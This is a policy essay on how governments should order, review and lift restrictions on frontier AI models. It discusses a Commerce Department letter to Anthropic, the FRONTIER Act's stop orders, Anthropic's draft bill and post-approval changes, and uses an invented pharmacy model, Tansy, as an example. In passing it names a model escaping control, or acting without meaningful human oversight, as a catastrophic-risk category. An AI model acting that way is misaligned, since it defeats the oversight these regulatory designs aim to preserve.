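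Lutnick made all three decisions, so responsibility was at least clear. Kessler told the committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review export licence applications, but an is-informed letter does not need their approval. Imposing the restriction was therefore easier than getting a licence under it. An application can take up to 90 days under the export rules, and Anthropic would have needed permission to serve foreign users worldwide, so in practice its only option was to negotiate.

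The regulation's standard, "unacceptable risk", doesn't tell a developer how strong its safeguards must be. Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the results in the report, though it ran those comparisons itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome. The government may also have had classified evidence. But if other models on sale posed the same risk, restricting one company's products would have done little to reduce it. A published control covering every model above a technical threshold would have been fairer, and Mayer Brown points out that BIS could use an existing temporary category on its control list for this.

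Six days after the letter, the House members still had to ask what would persuade the department to lift the restriction and who would decide. The eventual terms went beyond repairing the safeguards. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of 30 June cited Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for current and future releases as grounds he had relied on. He kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. An emergency measure about one weakness thus gave the department influence over future models. Kessler told the committee that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order.

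According to Spencer Fane, the letter of 30 June does not guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal if the department restores the controls. The export regulations allow internal appeals against many BIS decisions to the under secretary, Kessler. Even if they covered this order, he would have been reviewing a decision that his own superior had signed. Customers such as Legion had no role in the negotiations. In August five senators asked the administration what process affected companies would have in future.

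Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. In its statement on the shutdown, the company asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Kessler, responding to calls for more rules, told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

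Anthropic has the better argument, although it would benefit commercially from limits on the power. A statute could still let the Secretary act within an hour, but require him to show the developer the evidence the next day, exempt the people who test and repair the model, and go to a judge within a week if he wanted the order to continue. The judge could read classified evidence in private. Under those rules, Anthropic would have known by 19 June whether the government could defend its order, and Legion could have planned around that date instead of the uncertain end of a private negotiation.

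## Writing a decision that can be followed and reviewed

A decision should state what the developer may do and when, and give the agency's reasons so that a judge can review them. A better-drafted letter in June 2026 would have specified what Anthropic had to repair and how it could get the restriction lifted.

### What the document needs

A decision should name, on its first page, the official who made it and the law that gives that official the power to do so. The developer can then check on the day it arrives whether the right person made it. This was one of the problems with the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

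The document also has to identify the exact version of the model. The simplest way is to record the file's fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The decision should cover the filters too, because the same weights can be acceptable with a filter and dangerous without it. It should also specify the permitted use. A model that is safe enough for pharmacists may not be safe enough for patients, who are less likely to notice a wrong dose.

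The agency should state the standard in the statute's words. If the law allows a refusal only for an "unreasonable risk" and the agency refuses because a model is "not entirely safe", the developer can argue that the agency applied a stricter test than the one Congress set.

Findings have to explain how the evidence led to the result. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), US transport officials had dropped a rule that new cars must have airbags or automatic seat belts, because they doubted that the belts would help. The Supreme Court held that they had acted unlawfully, partly because they had not explained why they could not simply require airbags. An agency has to address serious objections and obvious alternatives, though it does not have to answer every letter it receives.

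An agency must state its reasons when it makes a decision. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a court can uphold the decision only on the grounds the agency gave, so its lawyers cannot supply better ones later. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court refused to consider new reasons that the department's secretary added nine months after its decision. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also requires EU institutions to give reasons for their legal acts.

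Each condition should require an action that an inspector can check, such as "refuse every question about a patient under 12" rather than "appropriate safeguards". The decision should also state the date and time it takes effect. An expiry date obliges the agency to look at the evidence again, which matters for a stop order as well as an approval. The decision should also name the court or official who hears appeals and give the deadline for filing one.

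### A safety case as the record

A safety case, a structured argument that Google DeepMind's framework requires for some models, can also form the core of an agency's record. Britain began requiring one for every offshore oil and gas installation after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case suits court review because it divides a large technical judgement into claims that a judge can examine one at a time.

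Suppose the pharmacists' model is called Tansy and its developer now wants approval for patients aged 12 or over. The main claim is that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is dangerous. Four smaller claims support it:

- Tansy gave no dangerous answers to 3,000 test questions about patients aged 12 or over.
- It refused all 3,000 test questions about younger children.
- The test questions resemble real ones, because the laboratory drew them from the records of 40 pharmacies.
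- The laboratory tested the version that the developer will release, because the fingerprints match.

The number of questions determines how low a rate of dangerous answers the test can rule out. If the true rate is *p* and the answers are independent, the probability of 3,000 safe answers in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001, so the test rules out a rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If the test had produced 1,000 safe answers from 1,000 questions, it would have ruled out only rates above about three in 1,000.

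The strongest objection would be to the claim about real questions. If hospital pharmacists ask about rarer medicines than the 40 pharmacies did, the calculation does not apply to them, no matter how many questions the laboratory used. A judge who knows nothing about language models can follow this objection and see whether the agency answered it.

The developer usually writes the safety case, so it cannot be the whole record. The agency should keep the version it read and note beside each claim whether it accepted the claim and why. It should also add to the record its own tests, the objections and any unfavourable results.

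Reviewers also have to read the safety case sceptically. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had left more than 40% of the hazards open. The people who should have been checking the document were reassured by its length and tidy structure.

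### Evidence that the agency cannot publish

Some evidence has to stay secret from the public but not from the developer, such as a method for defeating a filter, which the developer needs to fix the filter. Other evidence, such as an informant's name, can be kept from the developer too, because the repair doesn't depend on it. An agency can therefore put the first kind in an annex for the developer and the judge, and the second in an annex for the judge alone. The agency should number each finding in the public text and cite the annex that supports it.

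American judges already read secret evidence about licences. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit upheld the revocation of two foreign pilots' certificates after reading classified material that the pilots could not see. Withholding evidence protects its source, but people can hardly answer an accusation without knowing its details. British courts reduce this unfairness with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who read the evidence and argue for the excluded person. The advocates generally may not discuss the evidence with that person after reading it, so they may never hear an innocent explanation.

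In *Commission v Kadi* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether Kadi, a Saudi businessman, could be kept on a terrorism sanctions list. It held that judges may read confidential evidence, but that at least one reason sufficient to justify the listing must have adequate support. Kadi won because the authorities had not provided that support.

In its June *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed that someone reading the public version of a risk report should judge the level of risk much as someone with all the information would. This is a good test for decisions too. If the public text makes a model look safe and the reasons for stopping it appear only in the unpublished annex, the agency should at least publish a summary of the danger.

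### A model decision and a defective one

Suppose a Pharmacy AI Act requires approval for models like Tansy and allows challenges in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of publication. The agency could write its decision on one page:

> **Medicines Agency: Decision 14 of 2027**
>
> 1. I approve Tansy 2.3 under section 12 of the Pharmacy AI Act, on the conditions in paragraph 6. This is the agency's final decision.
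> 2. The approval covers the model and filter whose fingerprints appear in Annex A. Licensed pharmacists may use them to check doses for patients aged 12 or over. I approve no other version or use.
> 3. Section 12 requires 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is dangerous.
> 4. Our laboratory asked an earlier version 1,000 questions and found four dangerous answers, all about small children. The developer then added a filter. Version 2.3 gave no dangerous answers to 3,000 questions about patients aged 12 or over, and refused all 3,000 questions about younger children (Annex B). I accept the laboratory's evidence that these questions resemble real ones. The results meet the standard.
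> 5. A parents' group objected that pharmacists might leave out a patient's age. We tested 600 such questions, and Tansy answered nine without asking for the age. I accept the objection and have added condition (b). A hospital asked me to include younger children. I refuse, because no test of those doses has met the standard.
> 6. The developer must (a) keep the filter on for every user; (b) make pharmacists enter the patient's age before Tansy answers; (c) report any dangerous answer to us within 24 hours of learning of it; and (d) keep the weights unpublished.
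> 7. This approval takes effect at 9 a.m. on 15 March 2027 and expires at the end of 14 March 2028.
> 8. We are publishing this decision today. Anyone it adversely affects may challenge it in the D.C. Circuit by 30 April 2027. Annex B contains the test questions and is confidential, but the court may read it.
>
> Maria Okafor, Director, 1 March 2027

The agency could have done the same tests and written this instead:

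> Following extensive testing, the Digital Medicines Team considers Tansy broadly safe for healthcare use with appropriate safeguards. We have carefully considered all comments. The developer may go ahead for now, and we will keep the matter under review.

Some of the defects could keep the parents' group out of court. Others would help it win once it got there.

| Defect | Likely effect on a challenge |
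|---|---|
| "For now" and "under review" | Could block or delay it: the agency can argue that it is still deciding, though permission to launch has legal effect |
| No publication date or appeal route | Could block it: the group may miss the 60-day limit |
| Signed by a "team" | The agency loses if only the director has the power and she did not delegate it |
| "Tansy", with no version | The agency may lose for approving versions that nobody tested |
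| "Broadly safe" | The agency probably loses, because the Act sets a different standard |
| "Extensive testing" | The agency probably loses, because no finding connects the tests to the result |
| "All comments" | The agency probably loses, because the objection about missing ages was serious |
| "Appropriate safeguards" | Weakens the agency's defence, and leaves inspectors with nothing definite to enforce |
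| No expiry date | None, unless the Act requires one |

Careless extra reasons in a fuller decision give opponents more to attack, but a court would probably send the short version back to the agency to redo. A more serious problem is that nobody can write the full version in an hour, and a dangerous model may already be in use. The main federal proposals deal with this problem in different ways.

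### The FRONTIER Act: stop first, justify later

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

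The Secretary can start by issuing a provisional order before any technical assessment. He must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too urgent, in which case he must explain the urgency in writing. The order takes effect as soon as he serves it on the developer. It must describe the source of the risk "with reasonable particularity", along with the timetable, the restrictions, the criteria for lifting them and any repair that would remove the risk. The June letter to Anthropic would not have met these requirements.

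The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show the developer everything he relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order lapses after 45 days or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. If the developer requests a hearing immediately, it gets a decision by day 30 and the order ends by day 37. If it waits until day 10, the order can last the full 45 days.

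To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order, with written findings and reasons, while the provisional order is still in force. A final order lasts 90 days. He can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

These deadlines also favour the developer by default. If the Secretary has not decided a requested hearing by day 45, the provisional order lapses and he can no longer issue a final one. He also cannot issue another provisional order unless the facts are materially different.

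Under the bill, a provisional order is expressly not final agency action, even though a court might ordinarily treat a 45-day suspension as final. No court can review the order until the Secretary issues a final one, except for claims that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. That exception might not cover a claim that a particular order punished a company for its opinions. A developer making that claim could cite *Webster v. Doe* (1988), in which the Supreme Court required Congress to be very clear before it would treat a statute as barring constitutional claims.

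Only the federal district court in Washington can review a final order, and its ruling can be appealed to the D.C. Circuit. The district court has to set a schedule within ten days of the filing, and the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The Secretary had to justify the order at the hearing, but in court the developer has to show that it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

The bill handles secrecy less well. The Secretary must publish final orders and describe and justify any redactions, but need not publish provisional orders, so a suspended model's customers could wait 45 days for an official explanation. Congress gets a copy of every order within three days, with a classified annex if necessary. Section 8 entitles the developer to all the information behind the order but provides no similar annex for the hearing or the court, so the Secretary might have to choose between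 disclosing intelligence and leaving it out of his reasons.

Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The reported changes concern state laws, incident reports and audits, so the gap in section 8 may remain.

### Anthropic's draft: persuade a judge first

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico reported on 16 October, uses the same figures for harm but leaves the decision to a federal judge. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

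Critics objected mostly to how much the department would have to prove. Nathan Calvin, quoted in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi), wrote that the department would have to show in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would not defer to the department's view. The judge would also have to consider how a halt would harm the developer and others, but the draft lists no considerations in favor of a halt. Calvin called this an "absurdly high bar". He also read the draft as preventing states from enforcing court orders that suspend a model. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, preserves general state laws that do not target AI developers, so lawsuits like the one in San Francisco would have a better chance of surviving.

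Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considered the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He acknowledged one reason to limit the emergency power: a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse it. Two of Anthropic's models had just been suspended by letter, so the worry was realistic. But Anthropic would also gain commercially from making a halt difficult.

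Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces (thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". Anthropic would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

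Cimino also said the draft would not replace export controls. That leaves a large gap, because the Commerce Department runs those controls itself and could try another is-informed letter if a judge refused to halt a model, or if it preferred not to ask one. The FRONTIER Act does more to prevent this. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It covers any action with that "purpose or effect", which might include an informal request. The department could still give a different reason, such as the danger that a foreign intelligence service would obtain the model.

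### Speed, error and finality

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who stops the model | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Earliest effect | When the developer receives the order | When the judge grants the request |
| First decision by a judge | After a final order, which can be 45 days later | Before the model stops |
| Likelier mistake | Suspending a safe model | Leaving a dangerous model in use |
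| What the developer can rely on | An order that lapses unless the Secretary renews it | A court ruling that either side can appeal |

In a second response to the draft, thezvi argues that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, because some AI accidents might be irreversible. A simple calculation supports this for many emergencies. Suppose a judge needs a day to decide, and a warning has a one-in-ten chance of being correct. Stopping the model for that day is worthwhile if a day of real danger would do more than nine times as much harm as a day of mistaken suspension. A catastrophe of the size described in these bills could easily do that much harm, even compared with suspending a popular model.

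The calculation supports a suspension of a day or a week much better than one of 45 days. The harm from a mistake grows every day, and by the second week a judge has had time to read the evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the first person to hear the developer's objections may be a hearing officer whom the Secretary chose.

The events of June show the weakness in each design. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic would have received particulars and criteria for lifting the order. But the government ended the restrictions after 18 days, before any hearing decision would have been due, so no judge would have seen the case. Under Anthropic's draft, both models would have stayed available until the department persuaded a judge. The department might well have failed, since Anthropic's comparisons indicated that less capable models could produce the same results. If the government had secret evidence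 of a much greater danger, any delay in presenting it would have left the public exposed.

Anthropic's June framework contained a better option than the one in its draft. For imminent catastrophic risks, the government could impose a temporary remedy that would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. Adding that safeguard to the FRONTIER Act, with a period of about a week, would also solve the bill's problem with secret evidence, because the judge could read both annexes.

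### The Senate draft

Senate negotiators discussed a third design in September. According to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, they wanted developers to have a "duty of care", an obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under this design, the government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decision in federal court. The negotiators had not decided how much power the government would have.

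The Commerce Secretary might also be able to demand evidence that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and to send government auditors to test its products, according to CNA's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. A duty to produce evidence would suit safety cases, because the developer would have to set out its argument before an emergency. But a refusal on the ground that the steps were not reasonable would be hard to review unless the law or a regulation defined "reasonable".

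*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators had published no text by 14 September and that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. The talks were at a standstill by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

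### Nine questions from five senators

On 3 August, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly asked the administration how it decides to restrict AI models. Their letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) contains nine questions that also work as a checklist for legislation.

| The senators asked about | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
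| 1. Public process and standards | Yes, though "imminent" remains vague | Thresholds of harm and a court hearing |
| 2. Legal powers, including over foreign staff | One exclusive power for imminent catastrophic risk | A court order, but export controls remain |
| 3. Responsible officials | The Secretary decides after consulting an under secretary | The department asks and a judge decides |
| 4. Independent experts | Licensed assessors must refer imminent risks | Registered evaluators must report them |
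| 5. Notice, evidence, deadlines and appeal | Detailed, but judges come late | A judge hears the case first |
| 6. Criteria for lifting limits, and equal treatment | Each order must give criteria; section 8 has no rule on comparable models | The June framework proposed equal treatment |
| 7. Changes that officials demand informally | Partly covered by the exclusive power | Other agencies cannot suspend a model, but could still press for changes |
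| 8. Avoiding disruption for harmless users | The Secretary may exempt people or uses but need not | The judge weighs the harm of a halt |
| 9. The risk of driving users to Chinese models | No express duty to consider it | At most, part of the harm a judge weighs |

Neither design fully answers the sixth question, which is how officials will distinguish an isolated way around a filter from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. Congress could require the Secretary to list comparable models in the order and explain why he took no action against them.

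The seventh question is about changes to a model that officials demand, formally or informally, while the developer faces a possible export control or other penalty. The senators asked what the legal basis for these demands is and how the administration records them. A short written record would help even if the developer agreed to everything. Without one, the next official may not know what the company promised, and a court would have to reconstruct the agreement from telephone calls.

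The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days of receipt, with a classified annex if necessary. The framework for early government testing should answer much of the first question, but it was still unpublished on 10 September. President Trump said on 14 September that existing powers were adequate, which is relevant to the second question, but he did not say which powers he would use against a model.

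## When the system changes after approval

The agency in the invented decision approved Tansy 2.3 for one use by licensed pharmacists, with a particular filter. Within months the developer may want to retrain Tansy on new medicines, connect it to pharmacies' ordering software or offer it to nurses. The approval covers none of these changes, because nobody has tested them.

Rules on approval often assume a product that stays the same. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes the FDA's system for medical devices as an evaluation at one point in time, with the expectation that the device will remain largely unchanged in use. A law for AI systems can deal with later changes in five ways, which can be combined:

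- require a new review of every version;
- require one only after a material modification, a change large enough to need a new assessment or decision;
- approve certain changes in advance;
- make the approval expire;
- monitor the system and reopen the decision if something goes wrong.

### Which changes are large enough?

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that buys software for screening job applicants. Its staff start using the software to choose employees for promotion, feed it attendance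 records and add a feature that analyses applicants' videos. CERRE thinks these changes would probably qualify as a substantial modification. The retailer would then become the provider of a new system, with a provider's duties.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the software on the past year's applications, which could alter its accuracy for different groups of people, or lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu. The vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model. CERRE treats all three changes as ambiguous, and in June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines. The classification depends largely on how broadly the vendor wrote the original assessment, since planned changes do not count. Vendors therefore have a reason to plan for as many changes as possible, and assessors should insist on limits and tests for each one.

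A change to one system can also make another one worse. In a second example from CERRE, one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. If the first vendor recalibrates its system as planned, the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. Neither system has clearly undergone a substantial modification, so it is uncertain who would have to check how the two work together.

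The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's Code of Practice applies to general-purpose models, not the systems built on them. A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Further training, new tools, a material change in how people use the model, a serious incident or evidence that the original tests were inaccurate can be grounds for an update. If the signatory is changing the model deliberately, it must repeat the full risk assessment and finish the update before releasing the change. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin includes the repeated assessment in its timeline of the code. Signatories must also send the AI Office an update on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

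In the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, "material modification" instead means a significant change to a developer's safety framework. The bill's term for changes to models is "substantial modification", which means a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a catastrophic risk assessment necessary. The bill's examples are letting users fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a feature. The definition is somewhat circular, because a developer has to decide whether a change needs an assessment before it knows whether the change is substantial. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write clearer criteria.

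| Change | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | If unplanned and it affects compliance | If it materially changes what the model can or tends to do | Unclear, since the definition concerns deployment |
| New tool | If unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | Yes, if the effect is material | Yes, if significant enough to need an assessment |
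| Weaker safeguards | Probably, if unplanned | Yes, if the case for accepting the risk depended on them | Probably, though the bill doesn't mention it |
| Wider audience | Only if it affects compliance or purpose | If it materially changes how people use the model | Unclear |

The code has the best test of the three because it is based on whether the original reasons for release still hold, so it can catch a danger even when the developer has changed nothing. The FRONTIER Act's definition could miss a round of training that makes a model much better at hacking but adds no feature, unless the result counts as a new model. The bill partly fills this gap for the very largest developers by requiring a licensed outside verifier to report within seven days of determining that new abilities or material changes had invalidated its earlier findings. But, as under California's SB 53, the developer's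 own report would be due only by the day of release.

Small changes can add up too. Suppose a law requires a review if an update makes dangerous answers at least 5% more likely, and each of 12 updates makes them 4% more likely. If the developer compares each version with the previous one, it never needs a review, yet dangerous answers end up 60% more likely. If it compares each version with the last assessed version, the second update triggers a review. The AI Act's definition takes the second approach, because it refers to the original assessment.

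### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has developed advance approval furthest. The maker of an AI medical device can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three documents:

- a description of each planned change and the performance it should achieve;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with pass marks fixed beforehand;
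- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the maker will reduce the risks.

The FDA issued the current version of this guidance in August 2025, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). Once the agency has authorised a plan with the device, the maker can carry out the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. For example, the maker might retrain the software on more data of the same kind, make it work with another brand of scanner or adapt it to a subgroup of the patients it already covers.

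The plan doesn't cover a change to the device's intended use, or a listed change if the retrained software misses its pass mark. In either case, the maker will probably need a new submission before releasing the change. A maker that departs from the plan generally breaks federal law, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or a court injunction. Changing the plan itself usually requires another review. The FDA recommends that a plan list a small number of specific changes, so a plan to "improve the model" would be too vague.

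*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the final test. The developers also compared the two versions' results for subgroups of patients, to check that performance had not declined for some of them while improving on average.

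Few makers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that researchers found them for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts 22 radiology devices with plans cleared in 2025. These last two counts total 50, more than the 43 reported for all three years, so the researchers must have counted differently. The FDA's records may be part of the reason, because its database and its device summaries did not match for nine of the 34 radiology devices with plans.

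The radiology review also found that none of the public summaries specified how far performance could fall before the maker had to retrain the software. A hospital can therefore learn that its software may change, but not what would prompt a change.

Advance approval suits changes that a developer can describe and test beforehand, such as adding medicines to Tansy. It is much less suited to a new round of training on a frontier model, because the developer may not know what abilities will result. A plan for such a model could cover stricter filters and routine repairs, and require a new review for anything that might increase dangerous abilities.

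### Twelve updates in a year

Suppose Tansy's developer ships 12 updates a year and a full review takes 30 days. Nine of the updates are routine and add information about medicines. Of the other three, one lets Tansy place orders, one loosens its filter and one opens it to nurses. One of the routine updates has an unexpected fault that makes one in 50 answers about patients with kidney disease dangerous.

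| Rule, used alone | Full reviews a year | Days of review | Danger it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every version | 12 | 360 | Users find a way round the filter between updates |
| Review material modifications | 3 | 90 | The kidney fault, because the update looks routine |
| Approve routine updates in advance | 3, plus a check of the plan | 100, if the check takes 10 | The kidney fault, if the plan's tests are too broad |
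| Expiry after a year | 1 | 30 | Any of the 12 changes, for up to a year |
| Monitor and reopen | 1, if one incident leads to a review | 30 | Any of the 12 changes, until someone notices harm |

Reviewing every version would keep a team on one product for almost the whole year, and even an urgent repair would wait a month. The developer could combine its updates into four larger ones and cut total review time to 120 days, but a fault would then be harder to trace to a particular change.

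Even a full review might miss the kidney fault. If 30 of the laboratory's 3,000 questions concern kidney patients, the chance that all 30 answers are safe is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. The fault also adds only one dangerous answer per 5,000 overall, so Tansy could still meet the Act's limit of one in 1,000. With 300 questions about kidney patients, the chance of missing the fault falls to about 0.2%. A separate pass mark for each vulnerable group, like the subgroup comparison for Fibresolve, would help more than repeating the same general test every month.

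A sensible combination for Tansy would be advance approval of the nine routine updates, full reviews of the other three, a yearly renewal and a power to reopen. This would take 130 days, a little over a third of the time needed to review every version, plus 30 days for each reopening. The agency could save more time by combining the yearly renewal with one of the three full reviews.

### What people can rely on

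A developer cannot plan around an approval that the agency may withdraw whenever it likes. US courts usually assume that an agency can correct a recent mistake, unless Congress has provided another procedure for doing so. The FDA cleared a knee implant in 2008 but later withdrew the clearance after concluding that political pressure had influenced its review. In *Ivy Sports Medicine v. Burwell* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the FDA should have used the statute's procedure for reclassifying devices, which required public notice and comment. An AI statute should therefore specify how the agency can reopen an approval, including what it can do in an emergency.

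The grounds for withdrawing an approval before it expires should also be limited. New evidence of danger, a broken condition or false information in the application would be good reasons. The California DMV cited misrepresentation by Cruise as one reason for suspending the company's permits. A new director should not be able to withdraw an approval early just because they weigh the old evidence differently.

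The APA already requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice of the facts and a chance to correct the problem before starting proceedings to withdraw the licence. This requirement does not apply to wilful violations or when public health or safety requires faster action.

How much evidence the agency needs to withdraw an approval is partly a statistical question. Suppose the agency asks Tansy 3,000 new questions and finds one dangerous answer. That result alone does not give 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous answers is below one in 1,000, because it is compatible with rates up to about 1.6 in 1,000. Combined with the original 3,000 safe answers, it is compatible only with rates up to about 0.8 in 1,000, so Tansy still passes. The agency can combine the results only if both tests used comparable questions and the same version. The approval should specify in advance how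 the agency will count later evidence, so that neither side can choose the method after seeing the results.

An expiry date tells the developer and the agency when an approval is due to end, but under the APA a licence for a continuing activity does not expire while the agency is considering a timely renewal application. Such an application would therefore keep Tansy's approval in force until the agency decided, however long that took. Congress could write a different rule for dangerous models. An expiry date has little effect once a model's weights are published.

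A pharmacy should be able to rely on an approval for what it did while the approval was in force. It can't assume that the approval will last, but it should have time to switch unless the danger is immediate. In *Regents*, the Supreme Court faulted the government for ending an immigration programme without properly considering how people had come to rely on it. The developer of a hosted model can also replace the approved version overnight without telling anyone. The agency could require the developer to display the version number and keep the last approved version available. If an update turned out to be faulty, the agency could then withdraw only that version, and pharmacies could return to the earlier one.

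A developer also should not be able to escape a restriction by releasing the model as a new version. By default, stop orders under the FRONTIER Act would also cover modified versions of the suspended model and later models trained largely on its outputs. A developer that had fixed the fault could apply to have the order lifted, and the Commerce Secretary would have 14 days to decide.

### Does reopening allow a new lawsuit?

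Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *ICC v. Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers* (1987), if an agency reopens a case and decides the merits again, people can challenge the new decision even if the result is the same. If the agency refuses to reopen the case, a court can consider only whether the refusal was lawful, and it can't review the refusal at all if the request merely alleged an error in the original decision. Similarly, in the EU's courts, a decision starts a new period for bringing a challenge if it follows a re-examination of substantial new facts, but not if it merely confirms an earlier decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, each renewal of a final order would count as a new final order, so a developer could go to court again every 90 days.

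Suppose the parents' group misses the 30 April 2027 deadline for challenging Tansy's approval. In September, after an incident, the agency reconsiders the rule about entering patients' ages and keeps it. The group should then have 60 days to challenge that rule, but not the findings about adult doses, which the agency did not reconsider. If every small correction reopened the whole approval to challenge, the agency would have a reason to avoid corrections.

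Changes approved in advance are harder to challenge, because the agency makes no new decision when the developer carries them out. The group would have to challenge the plan within 60 days of the original approval, perhaps ten months before the update that worries it. San Francisco was in a similar position when it objected to robotaxi permits that followed a general ruling from 2020. The law could require the developer to publish each update made under the plan, and let anyone affected ask the agency to rule whether the plan covered it. A court could review that ruling without reconsidering the whole approval.
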